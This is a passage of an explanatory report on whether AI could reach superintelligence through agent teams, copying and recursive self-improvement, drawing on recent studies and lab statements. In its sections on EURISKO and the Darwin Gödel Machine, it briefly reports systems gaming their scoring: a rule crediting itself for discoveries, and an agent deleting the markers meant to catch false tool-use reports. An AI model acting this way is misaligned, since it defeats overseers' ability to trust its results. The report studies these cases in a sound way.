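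Voting also fails when all the workers rely on the same bad information. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, consider an agent that buys supplies for a company in six steps, from finding suppliers to checking the delivery. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds 53% of the time. In their example, the failures come from websites with outdated stock lists or unreliable prices. A hundred agents that read the same outdated list will agree on the same wrong supplier.

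### Copies and speed

Amplification requires someone to work out how to divide problems. A simpler argument assumes only a system about as capable as a person. Developers can copy software exactly, including everything it has learned, and run it faster on better computers. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's hardware allows. They find it hard to argue that this would not be superintelligence, even though no single copy exceeds the human level.

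If an ASI has to outperform a group of 30,000 experts who work for ten years, the group does 300,000 years of work in total. A million copies of an AI, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do as many years of work in about 11 days.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms also cut the cost of running a fixed system at least fourfold a year, even if spending on hardware stops growing. At fourfold a year, a job that needs a billion dollars of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

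But years of work by people of different ability are not interchangeable. A million people of median ability would not have discovered general relativity in 11 days, and perhaps never would have. The argument is more convincing for copies of an expert than for copies of a system that barely counts as AGI.

Some work also has to happen in order. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the greatest possible speedup from $N$ workers when they can share only a fraction $p$ of the work:

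$$\text{speedup}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/N}$$

If workers can share 90% of a job but must do the rest in order, five finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and a million at most ten times as fast. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared this rule with the performance of teams of AI agents on programming and data tasks. Consistent with the rule, teams generally gained more when they could divide most of the work, though the results varied between models. Running every copy of an AI faster avoids this limit because it also speeds up the steps that must happen in order. Speed may therefore matter more than the number of copies, at least until the copies have to wait for an experiment.

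Brain emulation is the extreme case of this argument. If scientists could scan a person's brain in enough detail to run it as a program, the program would have all of that person's abilities, and its owners could copy it and speed it up. Scientists could build it without understanding intelligence, as long as they reproduced the parts of the brain accurately. Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy made up of such copies.

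Nobody is close to doing this with a human brain. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. The wiring alone also doesn't determine how the neurons behave. Emulation matters here mainly because nobody could object that the copies lacked some ability that people have. It is still uncertain how much copies gain from working together, but researchers can already measure that with language models.

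### What happens when developers add agents

The broadest comparison so far is Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models on six kinds of task, working either alone or in small teams with the same total budget. In some teams a coordinator assigned the work. In others the agents debated as equals, did both, or worked separately while a program joined their results together. The average scores differed greatly between tasks:

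| Task | One agent | Best type of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

Over all tasks and types of team, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis divides well, since one agent can read official filings while another follows the news, but in the Minecraft tasks each action depends on the one before. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. Teams divided these few actions among several agents and used much of their budget on messages. The worst type of team, in which the agents worked separately, scored only 17.0%.

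Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and hurt when it does better. The rule has not held up well elsewhere. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested it in about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers. A team of three agents did worse than a single agent by 28 percentage points on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted a clear benefit, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did. The team's design explains part of the gap, because the agent that planned the work never saw the descriptions of the tools that another agent had to use.

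Both comparisons held the budget roughly equal, which is the right way to find out whether teamwork itself helps. But developers who want the strongest possible system can use a larger budget. GPT-5.6's multi-agent mode improved results this way on a command-line test where the model was already far above the supposed threshold.

Several experiments found that performance rises with the first few agents and then falls. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight copies of a model discuss each question in turn. In abstract algebra, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 61% with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight. However, the test had only 17 questions, each asked three times, so the drop from 73% to 65% is a difference of four answers. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not benefit from discussion. *Multi-Agent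 Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) also found that debate on a test of general knowledge worked best with four agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), the number of tokens used per software agent fell as the team grew, then rose again.

These results depend heavily on how the agents communicate. Genewein and colleagues expect AI organisations to need fewer layers of management than human ones, because an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. But in a debate where every agent reads everything the others write, each new agent adds to the others' input, and current models become less reliable as their input grows.

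Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, avoided this with a system that works like a small version of the web. Agents publish short notes on finished work, citing the notes they built on, instead of sending messages or taking assigned roles. Other agents search the notes and get only a few results at a time, ranked by relevance and by how often later notes cite them.

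With a 9-billion-parameter model, going from one agent to 16 raised the score on a difficult web-research test from 38.1% to 65.3%, and the share of theorems proved on another test from 24% to 56%. Eight of these agents scored 60% on the web-research test, while 16 agents that all read one shared record scored 26% with about the same computation. In a third test, agents looked for contradictions hidden in software manuals. One copy of Claude-5-Sonnet, a stronger model, found 10.6% of them, and eight copies found 57.5%. This test did not penalise false alarms, which favours large groups, but agents that did not communicate had the same advantage and found fewer contradictions. Scores for fixing software bugs stopped rising after eight agents.

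Qi and colleagues report that the system keeps improving as agents are added, up to 128. So the peak at about four agents in the debate experiments probably reflects a limit of debate rather than of groups in general.

Teams also do well when they can share work that a program has verified. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write software and prove it correct by dividing each proof into smaller goals. Giving extra model calls to one team worked better than using them for a second, separate team until the budget reached about 1,200 calls. For a single agent working step by step, starting again became the better choice after about 22 calls.

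No experiment has come close to testing a million copies. Researchers sometimes fit formulas to results from small groups, but a formula may already assume the answer. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a system of AI research agents, uses a formula in which performance approaches a perfect score as the number of agents grows without limit. The formula shows smaller gains from each added agent, but it cannot reveal a ceiling below 100%.

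### Whether identical copies are different enough

People in an organisation divide the work, and they also differ in what they know and how they think. Copies of one model can divide the work just as well, but they may all think alike.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this by asking how many independent workers a group is worth. They used a formula from survey statistics:

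$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents and $\rho$ measures how closely their answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. If $\rho$ is 0.5, 30 agents are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding more agents never raises that figure above 2.

On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies of a small model gave answers no more varied than those of a single copy. On mathematics problems, 30 copies were equivalent to about six independent ones when they only reconsidered their own answers, but to fewer than two when they debated. In one control, agents saw answers to unrelated questions instead of each other's answers. On the mathematics problems, they improved about as much as agents that reconsidered their own work, so most of the apparent benefit of debate came from a second attempt. Of the changes that Bertalanič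 and Fortuna tried, only mixing models from different developers raised the ceiling.

The copies in this study, most of them of models with only 7 to 32 billion parameters, also tended to be wrong on the same questions, and adding more copies cannot fix that. This is consistent with the Towers of Hanoi result, where the errors were mostly random slips that different calls made at different steps. As with the chess models trained on human games, voting can remove random slips but not a misunderstanding that the copies share.

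Copies need not stay identical, though. In the experiment with the shared notes, all the agents had the same model and instructions, but they read different documents, so they had different things to tell each other. Developers can also train copies differently, as the K2 Team did with the five specialists for K2-Horizon. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI could become a specialist through many lifetimes of simulated experience, and developers could then copy it as often as they need. They also note that much of the specialisation in today's AI teams is superficial, because developers just give the same general model different instructions.

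It is harder to see how copies could replace the differences in judgment that lead one scientist to pursue an idea most others dismiss. Nobody has tested this directly, but a million copies that share a mistaken view of which problems are promising could waste a great deal of computing power. Training them separately would help, but it would also make it harder for them to pool what they learn. Identical copies can do this by averaging the changes to their weights, which works less well the more the copies diverge.

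## The view that systems will improve themselves

In imitation, search and teamwork, people still choose what to train, how to train it and when to stop. The last view is that a capable enough system could take over this work. Each system would then help build a better one, and people would only have to build the first.

### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good had the idea by the late 1950s. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing an even better one, and an "explosion" will follow. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form:

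1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

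The third step has a gap, because Good compared the machine with one person, but large teams build advanced machines. A system that designs better than any single engineer might still do worse than the company that built it. Running many copies could make up the difference, if the work can be divided well among them. The fourth step assumes that each machine can improve on itself enough to keep the process going, which doesn't follow from its being a better designer than people.

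The argument also starts from a machine that already far surpasses everyone. Good thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost, but he didn't explain why. His guess about the design has held up much better. He expected a vast artificial neural network that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement and be taught much as a child is.

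### Chalmers and the extendible method

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill in the missing step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

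- **Equivalence:** There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
- **Extension:** If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
- **Amplification:** If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise allows for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next system.

The extension premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. He went through the main candidates:

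| Method | Extendible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Having children | No | Doing it better does not produce geniuses |
| Brain emulation | Not by itself | Beyond some point, a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent |
| Programming by hand | Probably | Programmers can improve almost every program |
| Machine learning | Probably | People can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer |
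| Artificial evolution | Probably | People can improve the algorithm or run it for longer |

Emulation could still lead to AI+ indirectly, for example if scientists modified the emulated brains or used them to study how thinking works. The argument therefore still holds if the first AI comes from a method that isn't extendible, as long as that AI helps people find an extendible one.

An extendible method leads to AI+ by definition, so the premise is only as plausible as the claim that real methods are extendible. Today's systems come from machine learning, and developers can train them for longer in two ways. More imitation of human text may bring a system closer to the limit of what its sources knew, and the supply of text is running short. Reinforcement learning against a reliable check has no such limit at the human level, as AlphaGo Zero showed in Go. Whether machine learning is extendible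 therefore depends on how much of general capability developers can train with this kind of reinforcement learning.

The amplification premise needs what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis. Let $G(x)$ measure how good a system $x$ is at some skill, such as programming, and let $G'(x)$ be the highest value of $G$ among all the systems that $x$ could create. The thesis is that

$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)} \quad\text{whenever}\quad G(a) > G(b)$$

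If people can make a system 10% better than themselves, and each system can make another at least 10% better than itself, 49 such steps multiply the skill by more than a hundred. If each gain is only half as large as the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers regarded such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he found the thesis of sustained gains plausible.

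A system that improves itself could become ever better at programming without becoming better at medicine or diplomacy. Chalmers answered that a very good designer does not need these skills itself, only the ability to create other systems that have them. This is reasonable for skills the designer can test, but harder to rely on for skills that nobody knows how to measure. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, since people or the systems themselves might choose not to continue.

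### What a system can improve

Repeated improvement need not be recursive. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, made the distinction precise with the idea of an improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. One round of improvement is

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\big(X^{(k)};\,\Phi^{(k)}\big)$$

- $X^{(k)}$ is the thing to improve after $k$ rounds. It may be a model's weights or its harness, which is everything around the model, such as instructions, tools, memory and code.
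- $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback, such as test results.
- $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ is the improver in that round.

If $\mathcal{I}$ stays the same, this is ordinary optimisation, however long it runs. In recursive self-improvement, $\mathcal{I}$ also gets better at producing improvements. AlphaGo Zero falls in between, because its search got stronger along with its network, but people had fixed the rules for searching and learning.

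Genewein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of self-improvement, which they compare with three ways in which human abilities have grown:

- **Genetic** self-improvement changes a system's code and design, including its training algorithms and chips. Human genes change slowly, but an AI system could edit its own code quickly and in detail.
- **Memetic** self-improvement works through data. Notes, proofs, training examples and software tools all save effort later. People built up their culture this way, and AlphaZero used the same principle when it learned from its own games without any change to its design.
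- **Cooperative** self-improvement works through organisation. Specialisation frees resources, which a group can use to grow and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm, hunt or gather to survive.

Cooperative self-improvement differs from simply adding agents because the group reinvests what it saves. Genewein and colleagues see arguments for it playing either a major or a minor role in AI. They expect genetic improvement to matter more for AI than it has for people since our species appeared.

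Self-improving systems also differ in how much people take part. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts the systems by who or what approves changes. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite selects the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies changes without human review. Nearly all the papers describe systems with a human on the loop. Very few study closed loops in which a system also rewrites its own definition of success.

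### EURISKO

EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed from 1976, was one of the first programs to change its own methods. It grew out of an earlier program, AM, which used hundreds of hand-written heuristics, or rules of thumb, to modify small pieces of Lisp code and look for interesting mathematical concepts. AM rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers but then stopped finding new ones. Lenat and Brown recall in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that the trouble seemed to be that AM could not find new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. The obvious remedy was to have the program discover heuristics too.

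EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as any other concept. Each heuristic was a record with slots for when it applied, what it did and how much it was worth. A heuristic for making concepts more specific could then also modify other heuristics, or itself.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of warships under a long list of rules. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* describes how the program designed ships, then repeatedly simulated battles, analysed the results and adjusted the fleets. It found, for example, that armour against energy guns was easy to provide. Lenat won a national tournament with its fleet in 1981, and won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. But he regularly checked the program's work and discarded unpromising results. He gave himself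 about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

EURISKO also learned to exploit its own scoring system. One rule rose to almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat's team could not see why at first. Whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could access all of the program's code, which would have included any safeguard, so the team finally put a small part of the code beyond their reach.

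The program stalled for a reason Lenat had not expected. Lisp resembles mathematics closely enough that short pieces of code express important concepts, and a small change to the code often produces another meaningful concept. In most other fields, a small change produces nonsense. EURISKO could rewrite its own rules, but for this to be useful in those fields, people had to design a way of writing concepts in which small changes often made sense. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) described the lesson as a need for close coupling between the form of a representation and its meaning. This coupling must also last as the program builds new concepts on old ones.

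For decades, nearly all the evidence about EURISKO came from Lenat's own accounts. According to LessWrong, an online forum that discusses AI, EURISKO's code became public only after his death in 2023, when it was found in the archives of the Stanford AI Laboratory.

Language models lessen the problem that stopped EURISKO. By training on enormous amounts of code, they have learned which changes are likely to make sense, so they can propose useful edits to an ordinary program without a special representation.

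### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter design. His Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with a program for acting in the world, and with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal.
2. While that program runs, a second part of the machine searches through possible proofs.
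3. The search looks for a new program together with a proof that

$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep the current code and go on searching})$$

4. If the search finds such a proof, the machine switches to the new program, which may also contain a new way of searching for proofs.

Here $u$ is the total reward the machine can expect from that moment on. The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find by waiting. A proof therefore shows both that the rewrite is better than the current code and that waiting for another one isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber called such a rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms.

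The design covers improvements to the improver without special treatment. A better proof search is valuable only for the reward it eventually leads to, which $u$ already counts. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) call the Gödel machine the strictest mathematical form of recursive self-improvement in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*.

Nobody has used a Gödel machine for practical work, because it must prove that a change to itself is an improvement before making it, and this condition is too hard to meet. The axioms must describe the machine and its surroundings accurately, and nobody can write such a description of the real world. Even for a fully specified computer, the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements cannot be proved from the axioms, so the machine may miss a real improvement however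 long it searches.

Engineers adopt a change to how a neural network learns because it worked in an experiment, and they can almost never prove that it will improve future performance. A Gödel machine requires such a proof before it rewrites itself, so it would have to reject nearly all of these changes. It would avoid bad rewrites as long as its axioms were true, but it would probably never make a good one.

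### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with an experiment. Their Darwin Gödel Machine, published in 2025, improves coding agents, each of which consists of a language model and the Python code that tells it how to work. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Archive.** The system keeps a collection of agents. At first it contains only one, which can run commands and edit files.
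2. **Parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive. An agent with a high score is more likely to become a parent, and one that already has many offspring is less likely to.
3. **Mutation.** The system examines the parent's failures on a programming benchmark and chooses a feature that might help. The parent then edits its own code to add that feature.
4. **Test.** The new agent attempts benchmark tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

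Keeping weaker agents is useful because a change that lowers the score at first may make a later improvement possible. The first agent solved 20.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test in which a program must fix real software bugs. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added more precise tools for reading and editing files, made several attempts at a problem and chosen among them, and kept a record of what had failed.

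The researchers also ran two restricted versions. In one, the first agent made every change, so the improver never got better. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on its latest agent. Both did worse than the full system, which suggests that self-modification and the archive each contributed.

The agents got better at using a language model whose weights never changed, and people had chosen the benchmark and the rules for selecting parents. A gain of 30 percentage points from changing only the code around the model is impressive, but new models have since brought larger gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly perfect scores in two years. A system that improves only the code around its model leaves out improvements to the model itself, which have probably been the biggest source of progress.

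The Darwin Gödel Machine cheated much as EURISKO did. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false reports.

Later versions changed how the system decides what to keep. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how productive an agent's descendants will be, because a high-scoring agent may still produce weak ones. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but holds them fixed for a period at a time so that the criteria do not change constantly. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that practical systems have all replaced the original machine's guarantee with statistical evidence.

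### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs that people choose rather than its own code. Some of these programs are part of how Google trains and runs AI. The loop is simple:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that gives any version a score.
2. The system takes some earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
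3. Language models from Google's Gemini family propose edits. A fast model produces many ideas, and a stronger one produces fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs each new version, and the promising ones go into the database.

The first results included an algorithm that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, which Volker Strassen's work of 1969 had made possible, needed 49. The results inside Google matter more for self-improvement:

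| What AlphaEvolve improved | Measured result |
|---|---|
| The assignment of jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average |
| Matrix multiplication code for training Gemini | Ran 23% faster, and cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| Code for attention, a central operation in transformers | Ran up to 32.5% faster |

These savings are some of the clearest evidence that AI can improve the process of making AI. Google measured them on work it needed to do anyway, and Gemini models proposed a change that made training Gemini cheaper.

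The loop is also weak. If each round cut training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds, and AlphaEvolve's developers described the gains as moderate and the feedback loops as taking months. The targets also suited the method unusually well, because a computer can quickly verify that code gives the right output and runs faster. It is much harder to measure whether a new training method improves a model's medical judgment or planning.

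### Better systems and better improvers

More recent systems apply self-improvement to work that is harder to score. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) describes a system that Alibaba researchers built for fields such as law, where the right answer may depend on details spread across thousands of documents. The same model attempts tasks as a solver and then, as a learner, examines the failures and edits a shared collection of instructions, skills and notes. It keeps only the edits that fix failures without breaking tasks that went well before. A learner can also divide the training tasks among several child learners, merge their edits and write notes for later learners on how the learning went.

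On new tasks from a legal benchmark, the share of answers that met every requirement rose from 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another. No human expert or stronger model revised the system. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the models' weights stayed fixed, and so did Recursa's harness. Zhu and colleagues leave changing either one to future work, although they expect the collected knowledge to provide training data for better models.

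A system that became better at legal tasks did not necessarily become better at improving itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, checked how often researchers supply the evidence for each kind of claim. They distinguished five:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The final system is better | A test on new tasks, with an independent grader |
| Gains accumulate | The same independent test after every round |
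| The process works reliably | Two or more complete reruns |
| The improver got better | The old and new improvers start from the same system with the same budget |
| Improvement compounds | Repeated comparisons of this kind, with growing gains |

New tasks are necessary because the version that scores best on a test may only have been lucky. If 100 versions of an agent each have a true success rate of 50%, the best score among them on a 50-task test will typically be around two thirds, even though no version is better than the others. A grader can be misleading too. In one study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy did not change.

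The audit covered 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems as self-improving. Of these 90, 60% tested the result on tasks not used to select changes, and 22% evaluated two or more complete reruns. The figures were lower, 45% and 14%, in a random sample that a person coded independently.

The evidence was thinnest for the claim that makes self-improvement recursive, which is that the system gets better at making improvements. This claim appeared in 26 studies, and 23 of them included a relevant comparison, usually favourable. But only four compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with the same budget. The restricted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which the first agent made every change, is useful evidence but does not meet this standard. By the later rounds, the restricted and full versions were improving different agents, so the improver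 was not the only difference.

Most researchers have not run the experiment that would show whether improvers get better, so the audit doesn't establish that they rarely do. It also covers only public papers, and the most advanced work takes place inside companies that publish selectively.

### The laboratories' stages and aims

Anthropic's essay, which appeared in June 2026, describes the transition in five stages:

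1. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote the company's code and documents themselves.
2. From 2023 to 2025, chatbots wrote short pieces of code, which people copied into their programs.
3. From 2025 to 2026, coding agents wrote and edited whole files.
4. By mid-2026, agents ran code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents.
5. At some future date, agents may design and train their own successors, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop".

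Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. The main gap between the fourth and fifth stages is judgment about which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

One experiment shows how much agents can do once people have chosen the problem. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

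Anthropic also tested research judgment more directly. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what to do next. A judge model that knew how each session had ended preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the later Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher could have done better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models were improving, but were still far from replacing a good researcher's judgment.

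Anthropic replied that large insights are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A system that can do this work may well speed up research that people still direct. Full recursive self-improvement would require more, because the system would also have to supply the rare insights or manage without them.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On the same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that also discussed recursive self-improvement (Willison, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a more than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

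Anthropic presents this as something that may happen rather than as a goal, and says it would probably be good to have more time. It wants developers to have the option of slowing down or pausing, and expects it would do so if the other leading companies verifiably did the same. Companies in several countries would have to confirm that the others had stopped, which would be hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

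## Whether a system can learn anything new from its own output

A system that improves itself has to learn partly from its own output. The theorems about information rule out progress by copying that output alone, but most real systems also get outside feedback or select among their own answers. Researchers have measured what models gain or lose with and without this feedback or selection.

### Model collapse

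Training models on earlier models' output without selection makes them worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) further trained a small pretrained language model, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They then trained the next model on a data set of the same size written by the first, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose between at each step. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

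The main cause is chance. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of the original text, and the model writes 1,000 words. The probability that the word never appears is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, and in that case the next model cannot learn it. Rare words and facts disappear one after another and do not return. Training errors and the limits of what a network can represent add to the loss.

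When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original text in every generation, performance fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, went further and kept everything. They argued that new model-written text joins human text on the internet and does not replace it. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could calculate the test error $E_n$ after $n$ generations:

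$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = n\,E_1, \qquad E_n^{\text{add}} \le \left(1+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{9}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n^2}\right)E_1 < 1.65\,E_1$$

If each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, the error after 100 generations is 100 times the original. If the data accumulates, the error stays below 1.65 times the original, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. Experiments with small language models and image models showed the same contrast.

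Later work has mostly refined this picture. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews a study in which the error still levelled off when researchers trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. It also cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even in a mixture of real and model-written data, under a stricter definition that counts it as collapse if adding more data stops reducing the error. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that errors can stay bounded even when no real data returns, but only if the amount of training data grows faster than linearly from generation to generation.

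*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a theory of very simple networks in which each generation learns from the output of the one before, and the data set settles into a more regular form. It is not known whether this happens in realistic networks.

All of these results concern how a system can avoid getting worse. Even in the favourable case, the error after many generations is no lower than at the start. To improve, a system has to treat its good outputs differently from its bad ones.

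### The pass@k test

Reinforcement learning with a reliable check does exactly that, and it greatly raises models' scores. The dispute is over whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. For example, a model might have these chances of solving two problems before and after training:

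| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 10% | 10% | 99.9% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better if it gets one attempt, but with 64 attempts the original model solves nearly everything and the trained one never solves problem B. In practice, researchers draw $n$ answers to each problem, count the number $c$ that are right, and calculate

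$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no right answer. If one of four answers is right, half of the possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this test on openly available models for mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. With a 32-billion-parameter model on Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, the starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts kept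 falling.

The models trained with reinforcement learning could solve almost no problems that the starting models couldn't. But a model trained by distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's written solutions, solved more problems than the starting model, however many attempts both were given. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning stays within the limits of the starting model, while distillation can extend them.

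Even if reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the starting model already has, it could bring out much more of them. In the same study, the trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256 with each of six training algorithms.

Pass@k can show that a model was already able to produce an answer, but not that it was unable to. A model that fails 256 times might succeed on the next attempt, and given enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof. "New" can therefore only mean that the model couldn't practically have produced the answer before.

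The distinction between adding abilities and amplifying existing ones is less sharp than it looks. Suppose a proof needs three steps, and a model finds each one once in 1,000 tries. It then finds the whole proof once in a billion tries. If training on easier problems raises the chance of each step to one in two, the model finds the whole proof once in eight tries, even though training only amplified its ability to find each step.

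### Longer training and stricter grading

One reply was that the training had been too short and had covered too few kinds of task. ProRL, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. It reported that the model learned to solve problems that the starting model had failed to solve even when sampled many times.

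*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) retested the released ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. The second ProRL model and its starting model solved the same 2,388 questions. The trained model also solved 48 that the starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. In a hard graph-colouring task, training raised the first-attempt score from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved everything. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts.

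Some of these differences are luck. A model that solves a question once in 4,096 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing every attempt in a test of that length. But luck affects both models, so it is unlikely to explain a ratio of 175 to 48. The test shows that longer training can add some abilities while removing others. It is less informative about reinforcement learning in general, because the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and so indirectly from reinforcement learning.

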